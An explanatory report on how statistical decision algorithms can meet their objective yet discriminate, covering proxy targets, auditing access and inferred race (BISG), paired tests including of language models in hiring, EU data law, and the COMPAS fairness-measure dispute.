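# Auditing and correcting algorithms that meet their objective but discriminate

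## How an algorithm can meet its objective and still discriminate

Companies and public bodies use algorithms to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud investigator. Many of these algorithms are statistical models. A developer runs a program over records of past cases to find patterns that predict some outcome, and the organisation making the decisions applies those patterns to new people. Such a model can pass every test its developer set and still treat women worse than men, or Black applicants worse than white ones, even when the code has no faults.

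### The parts of a decision system

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) illustrates the parts of such an algorithm with a toy example of a hiring committee. The committee knows each applicant's college grades and interview score, and it has records of earlier recruits, with their average performance review after two years. A developer uses these records to fit a formula that predicts an applicant's review from the grades and the interview score. The *objective* is what the system has to predict, rank or maximise. Here, it has to rank applicants by expected performance. The *target* is the recorded quantity that the developer trains the formula to predict, which here is the review. Each applicant's *score* is the formula's prediction, and the committee makes offers to everyone above a *threshold*, which it sets according to how many people it wants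 to hire.

A review is a *proxy* for how good someone is at the job, which means it is a measurable thing that stands in for another. A model's inputs can also be proxies for traits missing from the data, as a postcode can be for race in a segregated city.

The applicants in the toy example belong to two groups. The formula contains no information about group, yet members of one group meet the threshold less often because earlier recruits from that group had lower reviews. Those recruits' managers may have marked them down unfairly, or the workplace may have been less welcoming to them, but the formula is the same in either case.

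### Direct and indirect discrimination

Whether a gap like this counts as discrimination depends partly on the law. A *protected group* is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Direct discrimination* (disparate treatment in US law) means treating someone worse because of that trait. *Indirect discrimination* (disparate impact in US law) means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In Britain, section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers practices that an organisation applies to everyone but that put people who share the trait "at a particular disadvantage". Acas, the public body that advises on employment rights, points out that the organisation may not have meant any harm.

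A scoring formula is the same for everybody, so complaints about algorithms tend to allege indirect discrimination. An employer could still discriminate directly by choosing a target because it tracks race, though Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observe that this would be hard to establish when the target looks neutral. They add that uneven results alone do not make a target unlawful, since an employer may have good reason to want a quality that is unevenly spread. The employer's position is much weaker if another target would have served the business at least as well with a smaller disparity.

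The US government now disputes the part of this scheme that covers indirect discrimination, called disparate impact. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and Congress put it into statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, that its reading of the doctrine is unconstitutional. The Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private claims or claims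 under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

### Five mechanisms

A system that works as specified can reach unequal results by at least five routes, and one system may follow several of them.

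The target an algorithm predicts may be a poor proxy for what matters. For instance, an employer who wants good salespeople might train a model on sales closed, but those sales also reflect the prejudices of customers, who may buy more readily from some people than from others. The harm depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Random errors make the ranking noisier for everyone, while errors that are more common for a particular group move that whole group up or down. A US health algorithm had this effect on Black patients because it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British case. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent welfare claims, but fraud depends on the claimant's intent, so the department used an observable target, which was whether the claim contained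 any inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Independent investigators later found that the system's errors varied systematically with age, disability and other traits.

Some algorithms are trained to reproduce past decisions about people. At St George's Medical School, a program trained on earlier admissions decisions screened out women and members of racial minorities. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes such algorithms as inheriting the prejudices of earlier decision makers. If the earlier decisions were unfair, a model that reproduces them more accurately also reproduces the unfairness more closely.

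*How big data is unfair*, a 2014 article by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, explains why deleting race or sex from the data fails to prevent discrimination. Any sufficiently rich set of inputs encodes such traits several times over, and if the trait correlates with the target, training can be expected to use that information. In a model that scores résumés for programming jobs, the age at which someone began to program partly reveals their sex. That input is also a fair guide to experience, so the developer cannot simply remove it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue further that removing the most intuitive proxies just leads a model to less intuitive ones. Their argument applies where the trait helps to predict the target and no permitted input captures the reason more directly.

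Sometimes the target, money or clicks, is exactly what the operator wants, but pursuing it leads to discrimination because groups differ in what they will pay or how they behave. US colleges that tune financial aid for revenue can take a $20,000 scholarship that would cover a poor student's full tuition and split it into four $5,000 discounts for richer applicants who might otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four then pays $15,000 a year, which brings the college $240,000 over four years. Passi and Barocas cite this practice as having shifted support from poorer applicants to equally qualified wealthier ones. Wealth is not on most lists of protected traits, but where wealth and race are correlated, such a policy also divides people by race. Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, which the company defended on grounds of cost and efficiency, had that effect. Barocas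 and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation which found that the share of Black people whose neighbourhood qualified was, in many US cities, less than half the share of white people. Systems that place adverts to win the most clicks can also discriminate when the clicks follow stereotypes.

Finally, an algorithm can discriminate against a group because the group is small, even if the records contain no prejudice and there is no conflict over money. Training usually minimises total error, which counts each person once, so a small group has little weight. For example, a rule that is right for 95% of the 900 people in one group and 60% of the 100 people in another is still right for 91.5% of people overall.

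| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Smaller | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 915 | 85 | 91.5% |

The rule meets a 90% accuracy goal, but nearly half of its mistakes fall on the smaller group, which makes up a tenth of the population. Accuracy for that group could fall to 45%, worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, before overall accuracy dropped below 90%. Suppose a second rule is right for 94% of the larger group and 68% of the smaller. It would be right for eight more people in the smaller group and nine fewer in the larger. That is one fewer right answer in total, so training that minimises total error would produce the first rule instead.

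Small groups are also often at a disadvantage because a model has fewer examples of them to learn from and because patterns that hold for the majority may not hold for them. Hardt gives the example of a social network that tries to detect fake accounts. An unusual name is a warning sign among white Americans but ordinary in communities where names are more varied, so a filter with an overall error rate of 5% might be wrong about half of all ethnic names and make no other errors.

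### Amazon's recruiting tool

A recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the 2010s had several of these problems. Dastin (2018) described it in a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five anonymous people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh set out to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

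By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings of applicants for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon's engineers neutralised these terms but had no guarantee that the models would not sort applicants by other signs of their sex. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

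Bias was only part of the reason. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### What an accuracy test measures

To test a model, a developer usually holds back some of the past records, runs the model on them and counts how often its predictions match the records. If the model makes more errors on a small group, the overall count hides them, but counting separately for each group reveals them. A bad target is much harder to catch, because the held-back records have the same defect as the training records.

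Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence. Police patrol the first district more heavily and arrest 60 of the offenders there, compared with 30 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate residents of the first district as twice as risky. It will have no errors when tested against arrest records, so splitting the results by district would not reveal the bias. Passi and Barocas write that bias of this kind "does not show up in performance metrics", and that when training and test data carry the same wrong labels, nobody can tell when the model is making mistakes.

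Fairness tests can fail in the same way. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a hiring model on performance reviews, then uses those same reviews to check that the model treats groups equally. The company learns little from a clean result, because the reviews contain whatever bias the reviewers had. Adding more data does not necessarily help either. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which removing an input from a model trained on a proxy is guaranteed to improve its predictions of the true outcome. In the paper's example, a model predicts rearrest when the court wants to know about reoffending. An input that mostly reflects where police patrol will improve predictions of rearrest but can worsen predictions of reoffending.

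A system in use may also help produce the records that people later use to judge it. If a model sends more officers to a district, they will find more crime there, and the prediction will look correct. Barocas and colleagues describe a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac, who applied PredPol's published predictive policing algorithm to police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. Feedback from new arrests would have widened the gap.

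These cases differ from malfunctions. If Amazon's delivery estimates were always a few hours too early, comparing them with actual arrival times would reveal the error, and engineers would know what a repaired system should do. No similar check reveals the problem with the same-day delivery map, because the map did what the company wanted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the health algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Making such a system more accurate makes it better at predicting the wrong target.

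Coston proposes a test that developers can run before release even when nobody can observe the outcome that matters. The tester picks one or more acceptable proxies for that outcome, such as a university applicant's later grades or employment, and something the model should not predict, such as race. The test then compares the model's average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, on each of these, after adjusting the scores to suit each one. The model passes only if there is good statistical evidence that its loss on race is higher than its loss on every acceptable proxy. In Coston's admissions example, a model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because the test is designed to avoid passing bad models and can therefore fail a sound one. A model that reproduces prejudiced admissions decisions could also pass, if the tester accepted those decisions as a proxy and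 the model predicts them better than it predicts race, so someone still has to judge whether the target is appropriate.

### Audit, review and correction

Discussions of "human oversight" often fail to distinguish three things people do. An *audit* is a systematic test of a system's results across groups, done by its operator or by outsiders. In *manual review*, a person examines a single decision or recommendation, before or after it takes effect. The review may end in an *override*, a decision that departs from what the system recommended. *Correction* changes the system's target, inputs or threshold, or whether the operator uses the system at all.

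The example of 1,000 people shows that case review, audits and better models are poor substitutes for one another. A reviewer who recognises one of the 40 wrong decisions in the smaller group can reverse it, but won't learn from that file that there are 39 more, or that the group's error rate is eight times that of everyone else. An audit would reveal this, but would not by itself reverse any decisions. A better model would prevent some future errors, but would not correct the 40 already made.

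An audit can also be too narrow. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what the alternatives were and what would happen without automation. Their paper is an opinion piece, but the arrest example supports their argument, since an auditor who took arrests as given would have found nothing wrong.

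The alternative to an algorithm is usually a person, and people discriminate too. At St George's, the training data were admissions decisions made by people. A fair assessment therefore compares a system with the unaided human decisions it would replace. A disparity in the system's results does not by itself show that withdrawing it would help anyone. Barocas and colleagues report that statistical models have beaten human judgement, including that of experts, in many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks. They also cite a 2002 study in which automated underwriting of loans was more accurate and less racially disparate. That single study of lending is more than twenty years old and does not show whether the same is true of hiring or policing.

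Comparisons of humans and algorithms also tend to score both on accuracy alone, although human decision makers care about other things too. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason because they consider young people less blameworthy. In a comparison based only on predicting reoffending, that reluctance would count as a mistake.

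## Getting access and group data for an audit

To compare a system's results across groups, an auditor needs to know what the system decided about each person and which group each person belongs to. The operator has the decisions but may not want to share them. Often nobody has the group data, because the operator never asked for it or the law forbids asking.

### Levels of access

With *black-box* access, an auditor can only feed cases into a system and look at the outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor see the model's inner workings, such as the numerical weights it learned in training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) also describes *outside-the-box* access, which covers the code, the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Auditors can learn things from documents that they can't learn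 by querying the system. For example, an auditor who reads that a health algorithm's target is cost knows where to look for problems.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, since queries produce evidence about the actual system and let an auditor test cases that have not yet come up. But an auditor also needs records of real decisions, because queries do not show who applies in practice or what the operator does with the output.

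*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how outsiders have audited algorithms with different levels of access. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get individual scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and compared them with what those people later did. Researchers studying a risk tool at the US immigration enforcement agency got its records through court orders. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud without individual files or the ability to query the model. It had only *confusion matrices*, tables that count the right and wrong predictions of each kind for each group, yet its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net had neither decisions nor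 a model to query, but it knew the objective of the family allowance fund's fraud model, so it built a copy and ran invented claimants through it.

Zaccour and colleagues also measured how far poor data can mislead an auditor. They trained a model on records of people released on parole in Georgia, then audited it many times with deliberately degraded data. The model predicted reoffending more often for Black parolees than for white ones, by about seven percentage points. More than 10% of the audits with samples of 1,000 people wrongly showed bias against white parolees, as did a quarter of those with samples of 500. An auditor who had to train a copy of the model would have needed about 2.6 times as many records to come close to the full audit's result. Leaving one important input out of the files could also mislead an auditor who had to run them through the model.

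Counts by group were more reliable, even after the researchers added random noise to hide individuals. With more than 5,000 people, the results stayed reliable under strong privacy protection. But an auditor cannot regroup counts, so someone who receives only totals by sex cannot later check results by race or for older women.

### Who controls the audit

An operator can audit itself, hire an auditor or open its records to outsiders. Whoever grants access can influence the findings by paying for the work, keeping a right to edit or veto the report, or deciding what the auditor may ask.

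Two studies of pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games, were done under very different terms. The company funded the first, published in 2021, and some of its staff were co-authors. It examined seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid large gaps between groups. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about four million applications under a contract that they published with the paper. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of confidential company information, but it could not change or block the findings. It could delay publication by up to 30 more days to file patents. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper mention its efforts.

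The contract still left the company some control. The researchers could use the data only for the research programme described in an annex. The annex was broad enough to allow "various group-level analyses", but an unrelated question would have needed the company's consent. They also had to delete the data afterwards and could not pass it on, so other researchers cannot recheck the results without asking the company. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily.

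Auditors who collect data without the company's consent avoid such contracts, but the company can still pressure them. Zaccour and colleagues cite the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta, Instagram's owner.

### When nobody recorded the group

US lenders often lack the group data an audit needs. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2014) explains that federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are an exception, since lenders must collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity. For car loans and credit cards, a regulator looking for racial discrimination has to find this information elsewhere.

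Where the law allows it, the simplest way to get group data is to ask people which groups they belong to. Self-report captures how people describe themselves, but many decline to answer or never see the question. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. If applicants who answer differ from those who don't, the gap between groups may be larger or smaller among those who answer than among all applicants.

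An auditor can also link the operator's records to another file that contains the trait. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) uses North Carolina's public voter register, which lists names and self-reported race. Linking individuals requires names or other identifiers, which operators often remove before sharing data. It also misses people who are not in the second file, such as those who have not registered to vote.

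When neither method is possible, US auditors often infer race from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here *r* is a racial group, *s* a surname and *g* a neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that neighbourhood. The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to one.

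Suppose an applicant named Williams lives in a suburb with 1,425 white and 75 Black adults. In the 2010 census, according to NameCensus' *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, 45.75% of people with that surname were white and 47.68% were Black. To simplify the arithmetic, we ignore the remaining 6.6% and assume that the country has 150 million white and 30 million Black adults.

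| Step | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Williams | 0.4575 | 0.4768 |
| Adults in the suburb | 1,425 | 75 |
| Suburb's adults per million of the group nationally | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Product of the first and third rows | 4.35 | 1.19 |
| Probability (product ÷ 5.54) | 78% | 22% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant was slightly more likely to be Black, but adding the suburb reverses that. In a neighbourhood with 1,200 white and 300 Black adults, the same calculation gives a 57% chance that the applicant is Black, even though four in five neighbours are white. This is because Black adults make up a larger share of that neighbourhood than of the country.

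The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That assumption fails when relatives live near one another, for example. The CFPB's version also dropped people whose surnames were not on the census list, about 10% of the population. A Black person named Williams who lives in the suburb would be classified as probably white. *STRATA* (2025) cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

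### How wrong labels change the measured gap

In 2013 the CFPB relied on BISG in a case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method tended to overstate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented lender to show how this can happen. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses might assign everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood. The approval rates then appear to be 100% and 0%.

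Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group. Someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The weighted method gives exactly 40 points for this lender, because the lender treats neighbours alike.

Suppose the lender also favours group A over group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poor one. The weighted method measures only about half of the true gap, because it assigns both groups the same average approval rate within each neighbourhood.

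| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with one label each | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood alone | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Also prefers A among neighbours | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

Weighting therefore works badly when a lender treats neighbours differently by race, which may be what the auditor suspects. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows more generally that the standard BISG method gives biased estimates unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics.

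Xin and colleagues compared inferred with self-reported race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, which put 81% of voters in the right group but labelled 32% of Black voters as white. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age group and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race and $3.42 higher by inferred race.

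Mislabelling mixes the groups, which by itself would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. But the mistakes also depended on geography, because the method is more likely to label someone Black in an area with many Black residents, where premiums tended to be higher. This widened the gap by more than the mixing shrank it. The data assigns the same premium to all neighbours of the same age and sex, so it cannot show what happens when an insurer treats them differently. *STRATA* reports that a 2024 study of small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues found that errors in inferred race distorted approval gaps by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues list that study among those in which inferred race understated the disparity.

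An auditor therefore cannot assume that errors in BISG estimates are conservative. Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022 that inferred race generally cannot establish a single figure for a disparity, only a range consistent with the data. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one point within it.

### Paired tests

A *paired test* avoids the missing-data problem because the tester chooses which group each application suggests. The tester writes two applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, submits both and counts how often just one succeeds. Economists have long tested employers with fictitious CVs, and researchers have tested advertising platforms with paired adverts. In a 2022 study of 108 large US companies, applicants with distinctively white names were called back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

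In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied that study's design to 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

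Only pairs with different answers affect the result. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered yes only for the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only for the one with the Black name in 443. The difference is 510 of the 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, even after correction for testing many models, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for a small model from Meta. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

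Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias, but they did not test this explanation, and their comparison between generations relies on a single model from 2023. Other tests give reason for caution about results from a single design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews two of them. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that using a different signal for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The choice between asking the model to rate applicants and asking it to rank them affected the results about as much as the applicants' apparent group did.

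Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added CVs with no name as a control. One model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had a name, whether a man's or a woman's, than when it had none. Another model scored a well-qualified applicant higher when the CV had either name.

Paired tests also leave out much of what happens in a working system. Real applicants differ in their schools, addresses and careers, but a test that changes only the name holds these constant. With Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, swapping a female first name for a male one would have left penalised terms such as "women's" on both CVs, so the test could have found no gap. Paired tests are therefore better at finding direct discrimination than indirect discrimination. An auditor also still needs the employer's records to learn what instructions the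 employer gives the model, where it sets the threshold and whether recruiters follow the recommendation.

### The law on sensitive data

In the European Union, data protection law makes group data harder to obtain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, health and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an operator can compare men with women more easily than ethnic groups with each other. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examines the resulting conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law, and the exception in the EU's AI Act that originally addressed it. Article 10(5) of the Act allowed developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to process special categories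 of data to detect and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers operators of high-risk systems, and developers and operators of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, operators can also cause bias, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools for assessing permit applications. The newly covered groups can use the exception only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

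Processing must be "strictly necessary", a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep, as National Law Review reported in January. An organisation that relies on the exception must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
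- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

An operator may be able to meet the first condition by citing results like those of Zaccour and colleagues, who found that anonymising individual records can make an audit unreliable. The ban on access by other parties is a greater obstacle to independent audits. On its face, an operator can examine its own system under the ban but cannot give the sensitive records to an outside auditor, who would need another legal basis to see them. The operator could still give the auditor counts by group, if the groups are large enough for reliable counts and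 the auditor can trust the operator to have compiled them correctly.

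## Choosing a measure and testing for disparity

Once an auditor has an operator's decisions and knows each person's group, the auditor next decides which figures to compare. The same records can show a large disparity by one measure and almost none by another. In the best-known dispute of this kind, over a tool that scores criminal defendants, both sides calculated correctly but used different measures.

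### The main measures

Some measures need only the decisions. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and its *impact ratio* compares that share with the most selected group's:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people in the group

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Other measures also require data on what happened afterwards. Suppose a system flags people it predicts will reoffend, and the auditor later finds out who did. Each person then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the system flagged them and whether they reoffended.

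| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| Reoffended | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

The auditor counts these separately for each group and calculates:

false positive rate (FPR) = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

false negative rate (FNR) = FN ÷ (FN + TP)

positive predictive value (PPV) = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags, while the predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If a system flags many members of a group, most of those flags can be correct even though the system also flags a large share of the group's non-reoffenders.

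*Calibration* applies to scores. A score is calibrated across groups A and B if, for every value *s*,

P(reoffends | score = s, group A) = P(reoffends | score = s, group B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which the score must also be accurate as a probability. For example, a score of 0.7 is accurate if about 70% of the people who receive it in each group reoffend.

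Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still produce flags with unequal predictive values. For example, a court might flag everyone whose chance of reoffending is 60% or more. If most flagged people in group A have a 60% chance and most in group B have a 90% chance, a flag is right more often for group B, even though every score is accurate.

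| Measure | What it tells the auditor | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, impact ratio | Whether groups get the favourable decision equally often | Hiring, admissions and lending, or when records of the outcome are missing or unreliable |
| False positive rate | How often people without the outcome get a flag | A flag brings a penalty or an investigation |
| False negative rate | How often the system misses people with the outcome | A flag brings help, such as medical care |
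| Positive predictive value | How often a flag is right | Staff see only the flag and act on it |
| Calibration | Whether a score means the same thing in every group | Staff see the score and weigh it themselves |

Auditors of hiring systems often have little choice but to compare selection rates. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so nobody can count the false negatives. Comparing selection rates also avoids relying on a biased record of performance, but it ignores any real difference between the groups in qualifications or need. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify as a goal when predicting reoffending.

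### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a test of the scores in Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people, kept only the people scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, nearly 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new arrest followed within two years, and they treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk.

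| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

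COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

The developer, Northpointe (equivant), reanalysed the same data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. According to Chouldechova, Northpointe argued that the right test was whether a high-risk rating is correct equally often for both races, and showed that COMPAS passed at the thresholds of interest. In ProPublica's own counts, the two rates are close to equal, at 63% and 59%. Flores and colleagues, a separate group of critics, argued for calibration and found that COMPAS satisfied that as well.

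Raising ProPublica's threshold, which some critics also said was too low, does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get that rating. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

Errors in the data can also distort these measures. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, examined the dates on which defendants were scored and found that ProPublica had made an important error in its two-year data sets, which many later studies of fairness have used. If a data set contains too many or too few reoffenders, its base rates and predictive values will be wrong. False positive and false negative rates are less affected, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome.

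COMPAS did worse on calibration when ProPublica compared men with women. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the four quantities in the dispute are tied together. If *p* is a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend, then

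FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the system flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, so there are (1 − FNR)*pN* true positives. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

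Suppose a system has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups, but 50% of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Predictive value | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 180 ÷ 300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

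A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, yet someone who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in group A as in group B. The developer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 17%, but its predictive value or false negative rate would have to change. If the predictive value stayed at 60%, the system would miss 74% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. If the false negative rate stayed at 40%, a flag would be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. Staff would then have good reason to take a flag more seriously for someone in group A.

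Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, which does not depend on any threshold. They asked for calibration in each group and for two kinds of balance: reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. Call these averages *a* and *b*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

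p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b

Since *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, two different base rates can satisfy this equation only if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Every reoffender then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, so the system predicts perfectly. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. Similarly, a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

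The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a panel of judges or recruiters. Replacing an algorithm with people therefore does not avoid the conflict.

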